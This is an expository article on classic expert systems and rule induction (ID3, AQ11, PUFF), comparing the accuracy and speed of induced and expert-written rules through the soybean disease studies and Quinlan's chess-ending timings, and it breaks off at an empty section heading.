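# Performance and interpretability in machine-induced rule systems

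## Hand-written rules and rules induced from examples

A rule system is a computer program that decides cases by testing explicit conditions. For example, it might report emphysema if a patient's measurements pass certain thresholds, or a win for White if the pieces on a chessboard stand in a certain relation. In a hand-written rule system, people write the rules, usually from an expert's account of how he or she decides. An induced rule system uses rules that an algorithm has derived from examples labeled with the right answer.

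The choice between hand-written and induced rules became a practical matter in the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers had spent years looking for a few powerful, general methods of problem solving. By 1977 many had come to think that the harder job was storing large amounts of specialist knowledge in a form a program could use, and this raised the question of where the knowledge would come from.

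### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

The best-known hand-written rule systems of the period were expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, used the term for programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise. Shapiro (1983), in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, gave a stricter definition, under which the program must aim to match or outdo human experts at a diagnosis or some other skilled decision and must explain its decisions when the user asks.

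Such a program stores its rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, which matches them against the facts of a case and draws conclusions. A third module helps people add and correct rules.

PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests, shows why it is useful to separate rules from the inference engine. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a new product of his group at Stanford and a medical centre in San Francisco. All its knowledge was in 55 if-then rules. Under one of them, roughly, if the patient has at least mild airway obstruction and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume pass set thresholds, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale to 1) that the obstruction is emphysema. For the inference engine, the Stanford engineers took MYCIN, an older program about infectious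 diseases, and replaced its rules with the lung rules. By Shapiro's definition, PUFF was not quite an expert system in 1977 because it printed only its final interpretation. Feigenbaum expected that a little more work would let it show its reasoning, as MYCIN could.

Getting the 55 rules was the job of what Feigenbaum called a knowledge engineer, a programmer who works intensively with an expert on particular cases, turns the expert's reasons into rules, runs the rules on more cases and comes back with the failures. For PUFF the engineers used 100 cases, which they had chosen to span the range of disease. The expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated: his knowledge had gaps and inconsistencies, and some wrong diagnoses followed quite logically from the rules as they stood. On 150 fresh cases the program's diagnosis agreed with the expert's between about 90 and 100 percent of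 the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be. (Agreement with an expert is not the same thing as being right, a point that matters whenever an expert supplies the answers.)

Feigenbaum argued from projects like this one that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its inference method. If so, people can build such programs only as fast as they can get knowledge from specialists. In a passage that Shapiro quotes, Feigenbaum called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" of the enterprise.

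Getting rules from an expert is slow, Shapiro argues, because being able to do a task does not mean being able to explain it. A chemical company hires a mass spectroscopist to interpret spectra, but the spectroscopist may be no better than anyone else at describing how to do it. Experts have largely forgotten how they learned their trade. Feigenbaum made the same observation about private knowledge, which stays private because the expert cannot state it, even if he is willing to share it.

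Estimates of how fast people could write rules by hand were usually low. Shapiro considered one debugged and installed rule per person per day adequate progress. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, put the typical rate at a few rules a day and noted that a complex task may need hundreds or thousands of them. Shapiro compared the largest working rule bases built without induction, which had not much over 2,000 rules, with an estimate that a chess grandmaster remembers some 50,000 patterns. At one rule a day and 250 working days a year, one person would need 200 years to write 50,000 rules, though Shapiro conceded that a pattern is not always equivalent to a rule.

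PUFF needed less than 50 hours of the expert's time, plus some weeks of the engineers'. The interview method could therefore work well on a small, well-bounded subject, and the bottleneck is best read as a claim about scale. A stronger claim in the literature is that interviews cannot capture some skills, however long they take. Michie (1982) wrote of chess patterns that masters recognize easily but that are "effectively impossible to program". The case for induction rests on both claims, but they need different evidence. Measuring how long interviews take is enough to test the weaker claim, while testing the stronger one requires a task for which people have tried and failed to write the rules.

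### Learning from classified cases

Experts who cannot state their rules can still classify cases, and they are good at picking instructive ones, which is how they train apprentices. Induction derives rules from the examples they choose and classify.

The program needs each case as a list of attribute values together with a class, such as "won" or "not won". An attribute is a property that a rule can test, such as "the black king is next to the rook". The source of the correct class is called the oracle. Shapiro allowed the oracle to be a human tutor, the response of the real world to an experiment, or a table that a computer has worked out in advance by checking every possibility. Human oracles make mistakes, and the algorithm has no independent way to distinguish a mistaken example from an unusual but correct one.

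The algorithm must find a rule that classifies the training cases correctly, and there are nearly always several. In *Principles of induction and approaches to attribute based induction*, Kalkanis and Conroy (1991) gave a toy set of five people described by age, job and hair colour. Two students and a red-haired doctor belong to the class, and a blond secretary and a dark-haired nurse do not. "Students and anyone with red hair" fits all five. So does "students and doctors", and so does "anyone with brown or red hair", because one student's hair is brown and the other's is red. The first and third rules would put a red-haired nurse in the class, but the second would not, and the five cases don't show which is right. Any algorithm that returns a single rule must therefore have some preference besides fit to the data, which Kalkanis and Conroy call by its standard name, inductive bias.

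When two trees both fit the training cases, Quinlan preferred the simpler one. He thought it more likely to have captured some real structure in the problem, and so more likely to classify new cases correctly. That is a reasonable expectation, but it can be wrong, and testing the rules on the training cases overstates their accuracy because the algorithm made them to fit those cases. Some cases therefore need to be held back for testing. Kalkanis and Conroy report that a common practice was to build the rules from 70 percent of the cases and test them on the other 30 percent. Cross-validation divides the cases into equal parts, holds out each part in turn while the algorithm learns from the rest, and averages the results.

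Induced rules came in two main forms, decision trees and lists of separate if-then rules. A decision tree is a set of nested tests on attributes in which each path ends in a class, while each rule in a list is complete in itself. Writing out one rule for each path turns a tree into a list, but the rules keep the tree's order of testing, so each begins with the attribute at the root whether or not it matters to that rule's conclusion. Cendrowska (1987) thought this fault serious enough to design PRISM, an algorithm that induces modular rules directly. A classifier in either form can serve as the knowledge base of an expert system, and the inference engine and the rest of the program can stay the same.

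### How ID3 builds a tree

Much of the early chess work used ID3, an algorithm Quinlan developed in 1979 from Earl Hunt's Concept Learning System. Michie had asked him whether a program could tell, from patterns on the board alone, if Black is lost within a fixed number of moves when White has a king and rook and Black has a king and knight.

ID3 grows its tree from the top:

1. If all the cases in hand belong to one class, make a leaf with that class and stop.
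2. Otherwise, work out for each attribute how much a test on it would reduce the uncertainty about the class.
3. Put the attribute with the largest reduction at this point of the tree, and divide the cases according to its values.
4. Do the same with each group of cases.

The measure of uncertainty comes from information theory. Take a set with *p* positive and *n* negative cases, and let *q* be the share of the set that is positive and *r* = 1 − *q* the share that is negative. The entropy of the set, in bits, is

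$$I(p,n) = -\,(q\log_2 q + r\log_2 r)$$

where a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is zero when every case has the same class and one bit when the two classes are equally common. If attribute *A* divides the set into groups with *p*ᵢ positive and *n*ᵢ negative cases, the uncertainty that remains after the test is the average over the groups, weighted by their size, and the gain is whatever the test has removed:

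$$E(A) = \sum_i \frac{p_i+n_i}{p+n}\, I(p_i,n_i), \qquad \text{gain}(A) = I(p,n) - E(A)$$

A very small chess problem shows the arithmetic. White has a king and a rook, it is Black's move, and two attributes are enough to decide whether the black king can capture the rook.

| Black king next to the rook | White king protects the rook | Black king can capture |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
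| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |

One case is positive and three are negative, so the uncertainty at the start is I(1,3) = 0.811 bits. Test whether the black king is next to the rook. The two "no" cases are both negative, and no uncertainty is left in that group. The two "yes" cases are split evenly, which leaves one bit. Each group holds half the cases, so the average is 0.5 bits and the gain is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. The protection attribute gives exactly the same figures, and ID3 may take either. Suppose it takes the black king's position. One group is then finished, a test for protection separates the other two cases, and the tree is complete. Written as a program, it reads:

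```
if the black king is next to the rook then
    if the white king protects the rook then
        capture is impossible
    else
        capture is possible
else
    capture is impossible
```

The two attributes tie because there is one case of each sort. On a real board, a king is usually not next to any given piece. Suppose that in 100 positions each king stands next to the rook in 10, independently of the other king. Capture is possible in 9 of the 100. Testing the black king's position gains about 0.39 bits and testing for protection about 0.01, so ID3 tests the black king first. That order classifies 90 of the 100 positions with a single test, while the other order classifies only 10. Both trees are correct for every position, but they differ in speed, and the frequencies in the training set determine which one ID3 produces.

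Quinlan's example is larger and less tidy. It has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 suitable for some activity and 5 not, described by four attributes (outlook, temperature, humidity and wind). The initial uncertainty is 0.940 bits. All four overcast mornings are suitable, as are two of the five sunny ones and three of the five rainy ones, so testing outlook leaves 0.694 bits, a gain of 0.246. Humidity gains 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. Outlook gains the most, so it goes at the root. Humidity then separates the classes perfectly among the sunny mornings, and wind does so among the rainy ones. The algorithm leaves temperature out of the tree because the other three attributes are enough to classify all 14 mornings, but this doesn't prove that temperature is irrelevant.

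When the training set is large, ID3 starts with a random subset, which Quinlan called the window, and builds a tree that classifies every case in it correctly. It then tests the tree on the remaining training cases. If the tree misclassifies any, ID3 adds some of them to the window and builds a new tree, repeating the process until there are no errors. The window thus fills up with difficult cases, while thousands of routine ones stay outside. With this method Quinlan found correct trees in a few rounds for training sets of up to 30,000 cases with up to 50 attributes. He acknowledged that the method can fail to reach a correct tree unless the window can grow to include the whole training set, but he had not seen this happen in practice.

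ID3 picks the best attribute at each step and never revisits the choice, so it can miss a better tree, a limit Quinlan acknowledged. For example, suppose a class depends on whether two binary attributes agree, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither attribute alone provides any information gain, so ID3 has no basis for choosing either one over an irrelevant third.

The attributes can also be inadequate. If two training cases have the same value on every attribute but belong to different classes, which Shapiro called a clash, no tree over those attributes can classify both correctly. Sometimes the expert has misclassified an example. Otherwise a person has to think of a new attribute, and that person is generally the same expert whose inability to explain was the reason for using induction. The expert does not have to state how the attributes combine, but still has to know which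 features of a case are worth looking at.

### Samples and complete tables

The chess problem has two yes-or-no attributes, which allow four combinations. The training set for the rook contains all four, so no unseen case is left on which the tree could be wrong. The weather attributes for the Saturday mornings allow 36 combinations (three outlooks, three temperatures, two levels of humidity, wind or no wind), and Quinlan's table has only 14 of them. The tree's classifications of the other 22 are guesses, which may be good but could turn out to be wrong on a later Saturday.

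Philosophers have used the word "induction" both for generalization by complete enumeration, which Kalkanis and Conroy trace to Aristotle, and for theory formation from observed facts, which they trace to Francis Bacon. In machine induction, according to Shapiro, a rule induced from a sample is an informed conjecture, while a rule induced from every possible case is correct without exception. The second kind of rule is a compact replacement for a table of known facts and predicts nothing, because every case is already known.

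Chess endings with three or four pieces are small enough for a computer to list every legal position and work out its value. ID3 can then compress the list. Shapiro did this for king and pawn against king with Black to move, and for king and pawn against king and rook with White to move and the pawn one step from promotion.

| Ending | Legal positions | Distinct descriptions in attributes | Cases needed to induce a correct tree |
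|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 83,622 | 2,412 | 304 |
| King and pawn against king and rook | 209,718 | 3,196 | 175 |

Most of the compression happens before ID3 starts. Good attributes supplied by an expert reduce some 210,000 positions to 3,196 different descriptions. ID3 then finds 175 of these from which it can induce a tree that classifies all the rest correctly. This result is guaranteed only if the table and the code that computes the attributes are correct and there are no clashes.

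A single project can use both a sample and a complete table. For the rook ending, Shapiro had no table at first, and human experts, whom he called fallible, classified positions as he built the rules. The complete table served for reference and checking. A claim that an induced chess program is "100 percent correct" may therefore be based on exhaustive checking, even if the rules were not learned from a complete table. A similar figure for plant diseases or lung disorders could never mean the same thing, because nobody can list all the cases.

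### Three measures of performance, and readability

Comparing hand-written and induced rule systems requires agreed measures of accuracy, run-time resource use and development effort. Accuracy is the share of cases that the rules classify correctly, and it should be measured on cases not used to build the rules unless the training set was complete. Run-time resource use is the time the finished program needs to decide a case, or that time multiplied by the memory it occupies. Researchers who timed chess programs sometimes counted both time and memory, because a table of every chess position can be fast to consult but enormous to store. Development effort is the human work of building, checking and maintaining the system, and the knowledge bottleneck concerns this measure.

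A method can do well on one of accuracy, memory use and effort but poorly on another. Storing the complete table gives perfect accuracy without any induction, but takes a lot of memory. A tree induced from a hasty sample takes little effort, but may be wrong about rare cases.

Readability is separate from accuracy, which depends only on the answers a program gives. Two programs that give the same answer to every case are equally accurate, even if one is much harder to follow. Quinlan printed a second tree for his Saturday mornings that is also correct for all 14 of them but much more complicated than the first. Kalkanis and Conroy cite experiments by Leo Breiman and colleagues in which trees for the same problem differed only slightly in accuracy but had totally different structures.

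Kalkanis and Conroy list error and simplicity as separate criteria for judging a classifier, but add that simple rules tend to be easier to understand and often do better on new cases, since a complicated rule may be fitted to accidents of the training set. Shapiro, however, expected that ordinary induction on the chess ending with the rook might well produce rules that were complete but that no person could check mentally against a position.

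Performance and interpretability also require different measurements. Researchers can measure accuracy, run time and development effort with test cases, a clock and a record of hours worked, without reading the rules. To find out whether people can follow the rules, they have to test the rules on people. Shapiro's definition requires an expert system to explain its decisions on demand, so a program whose rules no one could follow would not qualify, even if it outperformed the experts by classifying every position correctly.

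## Accuracy of induced rules and experts' rules

Much of the evidence that induced rules are accurate comes from work on soybeans. In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois wrote down a plant pathologist's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, ran an induction program on diagnosed cases of those diseases, and tested both sets of rules on new cases. The induced rules did much better. Soybean diseases have no complete table to check the rules against, as the chess endings do, so the result depends on which plants the group tested, who diagnosed them, and how a program turned a partial match into a diagnosis.

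### The soybean experiments

Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease Diagnostic Rules*, published the first comparison of induced rules with an expert's rules. Michie (1985) gave a second-hand account of it in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. The task was to tell 19 common diseases apart. Each case consisted of a confirmed diagnosis and the values of 35 attributes, each of which had two to seven possible values. There were 307 training cases and 376 test cases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialized in soybean diseases and had developed his own taxonomy of them, supplied the hand-written rules in interviews. His rules diagnosed 83 percent of the test cases correctly, while the rules induced by a program called AQ11 diagnosed all but one correctly.

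Jacobsen then revised his rules with the computer's help and reached 93 percent accuracy. In round numbers, his first rules misdiagnosed 64 plants, his revised rules 26, and the machine's rules one. According to Michie, Jacobsen then used the machine's rules instead of his own as reference material.

AQ11 belongs to a family of algorithms that Michalski began developing in the early 1970s. Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990) explain in *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications* that AQ starts from positive examples of a class and widens the description without including any negative examples. It produces if-then rules, whereas ID3 produces a decision tree.

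Michalski and Chilausky reported a second comparison in 1980. It had 15 diseases, 290 training cases and 340 test cases, according to *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992), a collection of letters and notes about the data. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) gave scores for both sets of rules on 340 cases. These scores almost certainly come from the 1980 experiment, since the number of test cases is the same and Metfessel and O'Rorke give the 1980 result as 98 percent against 72.

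| | 1976 study | 1980 study |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 19 | 15 |
| Attributes | 35 | 35 |
| Training cases | 307 | 290 |
| Test cases | 376 | 340 |
| Expert's rules, correct | 83% (93% after revision) | 71.8% on first choice, 96.9% counting alternatives |
| Induced rules, correct | over 99% | 97.6% on first choice, 100% counting alternatives |

The two studies are probably not independent. The public copy of the data, which its donors credited to the 1980 study, has 19 diseases with 307 training and 376 test cases, the same numbers Michie gave for 1976. The 1980 paper left out four of the diseases, which account for 17 training and 36 test cases. So unless Michie took his counts from the later data, the second study reused most of the same plants, and the two results are weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be. It is unclear why the expert's rules scored 83 percent in one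 study and 72 percent in the other. The rules, the scoring and the definition of a correct answer may all have changed.

### How a partial match became a diagnosis

Michalski and colleagues built both sets of rules into an advisory program, PLANT/ds. For each disease, the program scores from 0 to 1 how well the plant matches the rule, then suggests the disease with the highest score.

A simple condition, such as abnormal leaves, scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Other conditions have graded scores. Bacterial pustule is most likely in August, so an expert might give August a score of 1, July and September 0.8, June 0.6 and every other month 0.2. Some conditions matter only at certain times. The rule for downy mildew requires abnormal, mouldy seeds in September and October, and the program ignores the seeds in other months.

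The group wrote the expert's rules from the pathologists' own descriptions of how they diagnose. Pathologists treat some signs as crucial and others as merely supporting, so a rule had a significant part and a confirmatory part. If *S* is the average score of the significant conditions and *C* the average score of the confirmatory ones, the score for the disease is

$$E = 0.8\,S + 0.2\,C$$

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 were the group's assumption.

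Michalski and colleagues give the example of a plant observed in August, when rainfall and temperature are normal, that has abnormal leaves with mildew on the upper surface. It meets every significant condition for powdery mildew, so *S* = 1. It meets one of the two confirmatory conditions, because the temperature is high enough but the rainfall is not below normal, so *C* = 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The plant also meets all but one of the significant conditions for downy mildew, which requires the mildew to be on the other side of the leaf. That gives *S* = 0.86 and again *C* = 0.5, for a score of 0.79.

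With the expert's rules, PLANT/ds drops any disease that scores below 0.65 and lists those within 0.2 of the top score as alternatives. In this case it diagnoses powdery mildew, with downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the lower surface, downy mildew would score 0.9 and powdery mildew would fall just below the threshold.

An induced rule was a list of alternative descriptions, any of which could indicate the disease, and had no significant and confirmatory parts. The program combined the scores *a* and *b* of two alternatives as *a* + *b* − *ab*. If both are 0.6, the result is 0.84, which passes the group's threshold of 0.8 for induced rules, although neither alternative would pass alone. Where an expert's rule had alternatives, the program took the larger score. The group chose these formulas and both thresholds by experiment but did not say on which cases. If they used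 the 340 test cases, the published results are somewhat too good for both sets of rules.

The expert's rules put the right disease first in only 71.8 percent of cases, but the program's list of possible diseases included it in 96.9 percent. The lists were short, averaging 2.90 diseases for the expert's rules and 2.64 for the induced rules. So the pathologists had apparently told the group most of what a program needs to recognize each disease. The expert's rules failed mainly when several diseases matched and the program had to choose among them, and that choice depended partly on weights the group had assumed.

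Induced rules have an advantage in making that choice because the algorithm builds them to separate the diseases in the training set. One of the two alternatives in the induced rule for purple seed stain requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. A pathologist would be unlikely to describe the disease this way, and these conditions could easily match a seed disease outside the list, but they help pick out the right cases within it.

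### Edwards's re-examination

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, wanted to use the soybean study to compare different rules and ways of scoring them. She got the data from the public repository at the University of California, Irvine. When she scored some of the test cases by hand with the 1980 paper's expert rules, she could not reproduce the published results, even for a simple rule like the one for brown stem rot. The paper did not fully explain how to score the more complicated rules, and she could not find the article that Michalski and Chilausky cited for the details.

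Edwards's letters and notes from 1990 and 1991, which Bloedorn and Edwards reproduce, describe two conflicts between the rules and the rainfall data. The expert's rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but rainfall was above normal in all ten public test cases of the disease. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert's rule required normal or higher rainfall, and the induced rule required normal or lower. The public test cases fitted the induced rule (four low, six normal), but a second file, which Edwards obtained from Michalski's side, fitted the expert's rule (nine normal, eight high). She could not tell which was right. If the rainfall entries were wrong in both the test data and the training data, the algorithm learned the error and the test favored it over the expert's correct rule.

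The public data also contained contradictions. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as normal but also as lodged (fallen over). In another 39 the stem was recorded as having no cankers, but a canker colour was given. Edwards attributed the first group to somebody swapping the codes for "yes" and "no" on lodging. When she swapped them back, only four contradictions of that kind remained.

A swapped code does not harm an induction algorithm if the swap is consistent across the training and test data, because the algorithm learns the opposite test. An expert's rule that mentions lodging would be wrong every time. The effect seems to have been limited, though, because only the rule for brown stem rot mentions lodging. When Edwards corrected the contradictions and re-ran one of the rule sets she was comparing, the mean rate at which it identified the right disease rose only from 82.9 to 83.0 percent,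 but the correction removed 73 false identifications of brown stem rot. These percentages are her own averages over 15 diseases and are unrelated to the 83 percent of the 1976 study.

Her counts also allow a rough estimate of how much these faults could matter. Rhizoctonia root rot, phyllosticta leaf spot and brown stem rot make up 44 of the 340 test cases, or 13 percent. Even if the faulty conditions had made the expert's rules get all 44 wrong, that would explain only half of the 26-point gap on first choices. The faults could have caused more errors than that, because a faulty rule can also outscore the right one on plants with other diseases, as the 73 false identifications suggest.

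Edwards suspected that her data were not the ones Michalski and Chilausky had used. The number of cases of each disease agreed with the 1980 paper, so she took her copy to be a variant of the original. The second file differed more, with 50 attributes, 17 cases of each disease and no division into training and test cases. Eric Bloedorn of George Mason University, who passed her notes on in 1992, wrote that his university held the data from the 1980 paper and that they differed from the public copy. Her failure to reproduce the results therefore does not refute them, but it is a reason to put less weight on the 71.8 percent than on the score of the induced rules. The induced rules' score has some independent support. According to the documentation of the *Large Soybean Database* (1988), another learning program, IWN, reached 97.1 percent after training on 290 cases, close to the original 97.6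 percent.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The soybean scores support the general claim that induced rules are more accurate than experts' rules only if the two were compared on equal terms and the test resembled real use.

Both sets of rules used the same attributes, but Michalski and colleagues had picked ones that a grower could report without a microscope, and a pathologist may be used to relying on others. In *Some comments on rule induction*, a reply to the critic B. P. Bloomfield, Bratko and Michie point out that no rule can exceed the power of the language used to describe the cases, and that this is as true of hand-written rules as of induced ones. The restriction may still handicap experts more, because an algorithm can search the permitted attributes for the best substitute for a missing one, while an expert can only guess.

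The algorithm and Jacobsen worked from different information. The algorithm had about 300 diagnosed cases. Jacobsen had seen far more plants, but his first rules came from interviews, and Michie does not mention any testing and correction before they scored 83 percent. (PUFF's engineers, by contrast, corrected their lung rules on 100 cases before trying them on new ones.) Once Jacobsen could work with the computer, he closed about 60 percent of the gap with the induced rules, so a lack of feedback probably explains much of the original gap. If he revised his rules against the test cases, which is unclear from Michie's account, the revised rules' score of 93 percent overstates their accuracy.

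The labels must also be reliable. Pathologists made the diagnoses in the training set, so the induced rules would repeat any mistake that pathologists regularly make, and a test with labels from the same source would count that mistake as a correct diagnosis. Michie calls the 1976 diagnoses "confirmed" but does not say how they were confirmed.

Successful imitation of an expert is still useful. Michie mentions EARL, an induced program that diagnoses faults in large transformers from the gases in their cooling fluid. It agreed with the expert it imitates in all 30 test cases. That is a good result, but the test was small. A program that disagreed with the expert in one case out of 20 would still have about one chance in five of agreeing in all 30. For some tasks, rules can be induced from actual outcomes instead of an expert's decisions. Helmut Braun, a student at Illinois, induced rules for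 forecasting the Dow Jones index in both ways, first from a professional forecaster's past decisions and then from what the index had actually done. Michie thought the second method should generally give better rules.

Induction does not always do better, and noisy cases seem to be one reason. Metfessel and O'Rorke summarize a study by Carter and Catlett of credit card applications, a task on which human assessors often disagree. Of the 690 applications, Carter and Catlett used 340 to train ID3, 150 to choose attributes and settings over some 30 trees, and the remaining 200 for a final test. ID3 was right about 80 percent of the time on the final test, no better than the existing method. C4, a successor that collapses some of the tree's branches into single leaves to avoid fitting accidents of the training set, reached about 85 percent. This improvement was statistically significant, but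 it amounts to about ten of the 200 applications, a much smaller margin than in the soybean studies.

A test set should also resemble the cases that users will meet, in roughly the same proportions. Four diseases make up 202 of the 340 soybean test cases, and nine others have ten cases each. Both sets of rules could score quite differently in a season with a different mix of diseases. The training and test cases probably came from the same collection, and if so, the induced rules had the further advantage of learning from the same mix they were tested on.

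Studies of thyroid diagnosis have chosen test cases in different ways. *Evaluation of the Use of Induction in the Development of a Medical Expert System* (1994) describes an earlier study that compared three programs. Two were produced by applying induction to previously diagnosed cases and to rules that an expert had generated, and a knowledge engineer and an expert built the third by the usual method. The induced programs diagnosed a set of test cases better. The 1994 evaluation instead compared each program's diagnosis with the expert's for every distinct combination of the indicating factors. This test covers rare combinations that a sample of patients would miss but gives them the same weight as common ones, so a program can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

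Counting correct answers also treats all errors as equally bad. Metfessel and O'Rorke describe a study in Miami in which Expert-Ease, a commercial relative of ID3, learned from 25 patients with suspected heart attacks and then classified 47 of 50 others correctly. They say this compared favourably with physicians, who are often too cautious, since only about 60 percent of the patients admitted to the unit with a suspected heart attack had had one. But sending home a patient who has had a heart attack is a much worse mistake than admitting one with angina, so the physicians may have deliberately accepted a lower score.

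It is hard to put equal effort into both sides of a comparison, and the people who run it often favour one. Michalski had invented AQ, and Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease, as he and Bratko disclosed. These interests need not have biased the results, and in the soybean work Michalski and colleagues gave the expert's rules a richer notation than the induced rules and a separate scoring formula. A stronger test would still have let advocates of hand-written rules write the expert rules, with the same training cases and as much time as they wanted.

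### Why an expert's rules can be worse than the expert

In the soybean data, the pathologists' diagnoses were treated as the correct answers, yet rules written from the pathologists' own descriptions ranked the correct disease first in only 72 percent of cases. This gap between the experts' diagnoses and their stated rules does not depend on how well induction performed, although Edwards's doubts about the figure apply to the gap too.

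Bratko and Michie call such an expert "subarticulate" and treat the gap as a regular finding, which they trace to the 1976 experiment. Michie, like Shapiro and Feigenbaum, attributes it to knowledge that experts cannot state. He also reports that tests in his Edinburgh laboratory showed the inaccessible share of a skill growing with the difficulty of the task, which implies that patient interviewing cannot always extract the rules. He calls these tests extensive and conclusive but gives no figures for them in the article.

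Experts also find rules awkward to write. Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, notes that subject experts wrote only about five to seven inference rules each during the evaluation of one system for entering knowledge. They could have written so few because the notation was unfamiliar, as much as because they had knowledge that nobody can state.

The soybean scores suggest a less mysterious explanation, which is that experts' descriptions of diseases leave out many of the comparisons needed for diagnosis. A pathologist asked about downy mildew will describe downy mildew, but a program has to distinguish it from everything else the plant might have, so it needs to know how strongly each sign counts against each competitor. Fifteen diseases make 105 pairs, and hardly anyone could go through them all from memory. Yet the same pathologist can look at a plant and name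 the disease, and an algorithm can extract the comparisons from a few hundred such diagnoses.

A long, careful description can even make an expert's rule less accurate. Michie observes that experts easily name relevant measurements but often add redundant ones. An induction algorithm leaves these out. PLANT/ds gave every significant condition in an expert's rule equal weight in the average, so each extra condition reduced the influence of the others. A plant with mildew on the wrong side of the leaf could still score 0.79 for downy mildew, because the side of the leaf counted no more than the stem being normal.

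If this explanation is right, experts can supply much of what their rules lacked once they see where the rules go wrong. Jacobsen's improvement from 83 to 93 percent fits this explanation well, since he made it by revising stated rules. His revised rules still got about 26 plants wrong, compared with the machine's one. These remaining errors are better evidence for Michie's stronger claim that some of the skill cannot be stated at all, though more time and feedback might have reduced them too.

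## Running speed of induced and hand-written programs

Rules for chess need to be fast as well as accurate, because a program may have to judge thousands of positions before it makes one move, whereas a grower can wait a few seconds for a soybean diagnosis. Chess endings also don't have the doubtful labels that weaken the soybean results, so researchers can compare the speeds of programs that all give the same answers.

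In *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games*, Quinlan (1983) compared the running speed of induced and hand-written programs on the ending of king and rook against king and knight, which Michie had suggested to him. The programs had to decide whether the knight's side was lost within two ply or within three, where a ply is a single move by one player.

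### The problem and the five methods

A king and rook can force checkmate against a bare king, so Black, who has the knight, is lost if White can give checkmate or capture the knight safely. In the two-ply problem, Black moves first and is lost if every Black move allows White to do one of these. In the three-ply problem, White moves first and needs a move that leaves Black lost in two ply.

Suppose a white rook on e1 checks a black king on e5, with the black knight behind it on e8 and the white king far away on a1. The black king has to leave the e-file. It can't reach a square that protects the knight, so the rook captures the knight next move, and the position is lost in two ply.

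Quinlan compared five ways of deciding the two-ply problem:

- **Minimax search** tries Black's moves and White's replies to each, on the assumption that both sides choose their best move.
- **Specialized search**, which Quinlan wrote by hand, also looks ahead but uses patterns on the board to direct the search.
- **Look-up** finds the position in a table of answers that a computer has worked out in advance.
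- **The first decision tree** is one that ID3 induced from positions described by 25 attributes.
- **The second decision tree** is one that ID3 induced from the same positions described by 23 different attributes.

He timed them on 1,000 random positions. Michie reprinted the times for three of the methods with the memory each needed, and multiplied each method's time by its memory.

| Two-ply method | Time per position (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) | Time × memory |
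|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 7.67 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Specialized search | 1.42 | – | – |
| Look-up | 1.12 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| First tree | 1.37 | – | – |
| Second tree | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The second tree was the fastest, about eight times as fast as minimax. Look-up took only 17 percent longer than the second tree, and the specialized search took about 50 percent longer. The first tree, built from Quinlan's first set of attributes, was slower than look-up and had no practical speed advantage over the specialized search, which he wrote by hand.

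The ranking changes when memory is counted as well as time. Look-up was nearly as fast as the second tree but needed 27 times as much memory, so its product of time and memory was by far the worst. Minimax needed the least memory of the three, but it was so slow that its product was almost seven times that of the tree. The product is a reasonable measure when memory is scarce and a program that uses a lot of it leaves too little for other programs. If memory is plentiful, only the time column matters.

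### Three ply and the fivefold claim

The three-ply comparison covered three methods.

| Three-ply method | Time per position (milliseconds) | Multiple of the tree's time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax search | 285.0 | 84 |
| Specialized search | 17.5 | 5.1 |
| Decision tree | 3.4 | 1 |

At these speeds, minimax would need nearly five minutes to classify 1,000 positions, the specialized search 17.5 seconds, and the tree 3.4 seconds. The third ply made minimax 37 times slower and the specialized search 12 times slower. The three-ply tree took only about three and a half times as long as the better two-ply tree.

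Later writers repeated a claim based on the ratio of 5.1 without stating its conditions. Shapiro, for instance, credited Quinlan with descriptions that had five times the run-time efficiency of "the best human-produced descriptions". That figure applies only to the three-ply problem, and the ratio for two-ply is about 1.5. Quinlan alone wrote the human-produced program for each problem.

Michie compared the programs separately on the two problems. He reported that Quinlan's "own best effort" at a hand-coded search was about 30 percent less economical than the induced tree, and that the difference rose to 400 percent on a more complex problem. The second figure matches the three-ply times, since the search's 17.5 milliseconds is about 415 percent more than the tree's 3.4. The first doesn't match as well, because the search's 1.42 milliseconds is 48 percent more than the tree's 0.96. Michie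 may have meant that the tree took about 30 percent less time than the search, which is close to the 32 percent these times give. In that case his two percentages have different bases, and comparing them exaggerates the change. Or he may have meant the product of time and memory, which would have been 30 percent higher for a specialized search that used about 2,200 words of memory than for the tree.

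The three-ply comparison did not include a look-up table, which could well have been the fastest method. The table stores one answer for each position, so finding an entry takes the same time whether the answer took two ply or three to work out. If look-up again took about 1.1 milliseconds, it would have been three times as fast as the tree, though it would still have used far more memory. The tree's advantage over search grew with the depth of the problem, but its small lead over look-up probably disappeared.

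### Why the tree is fast

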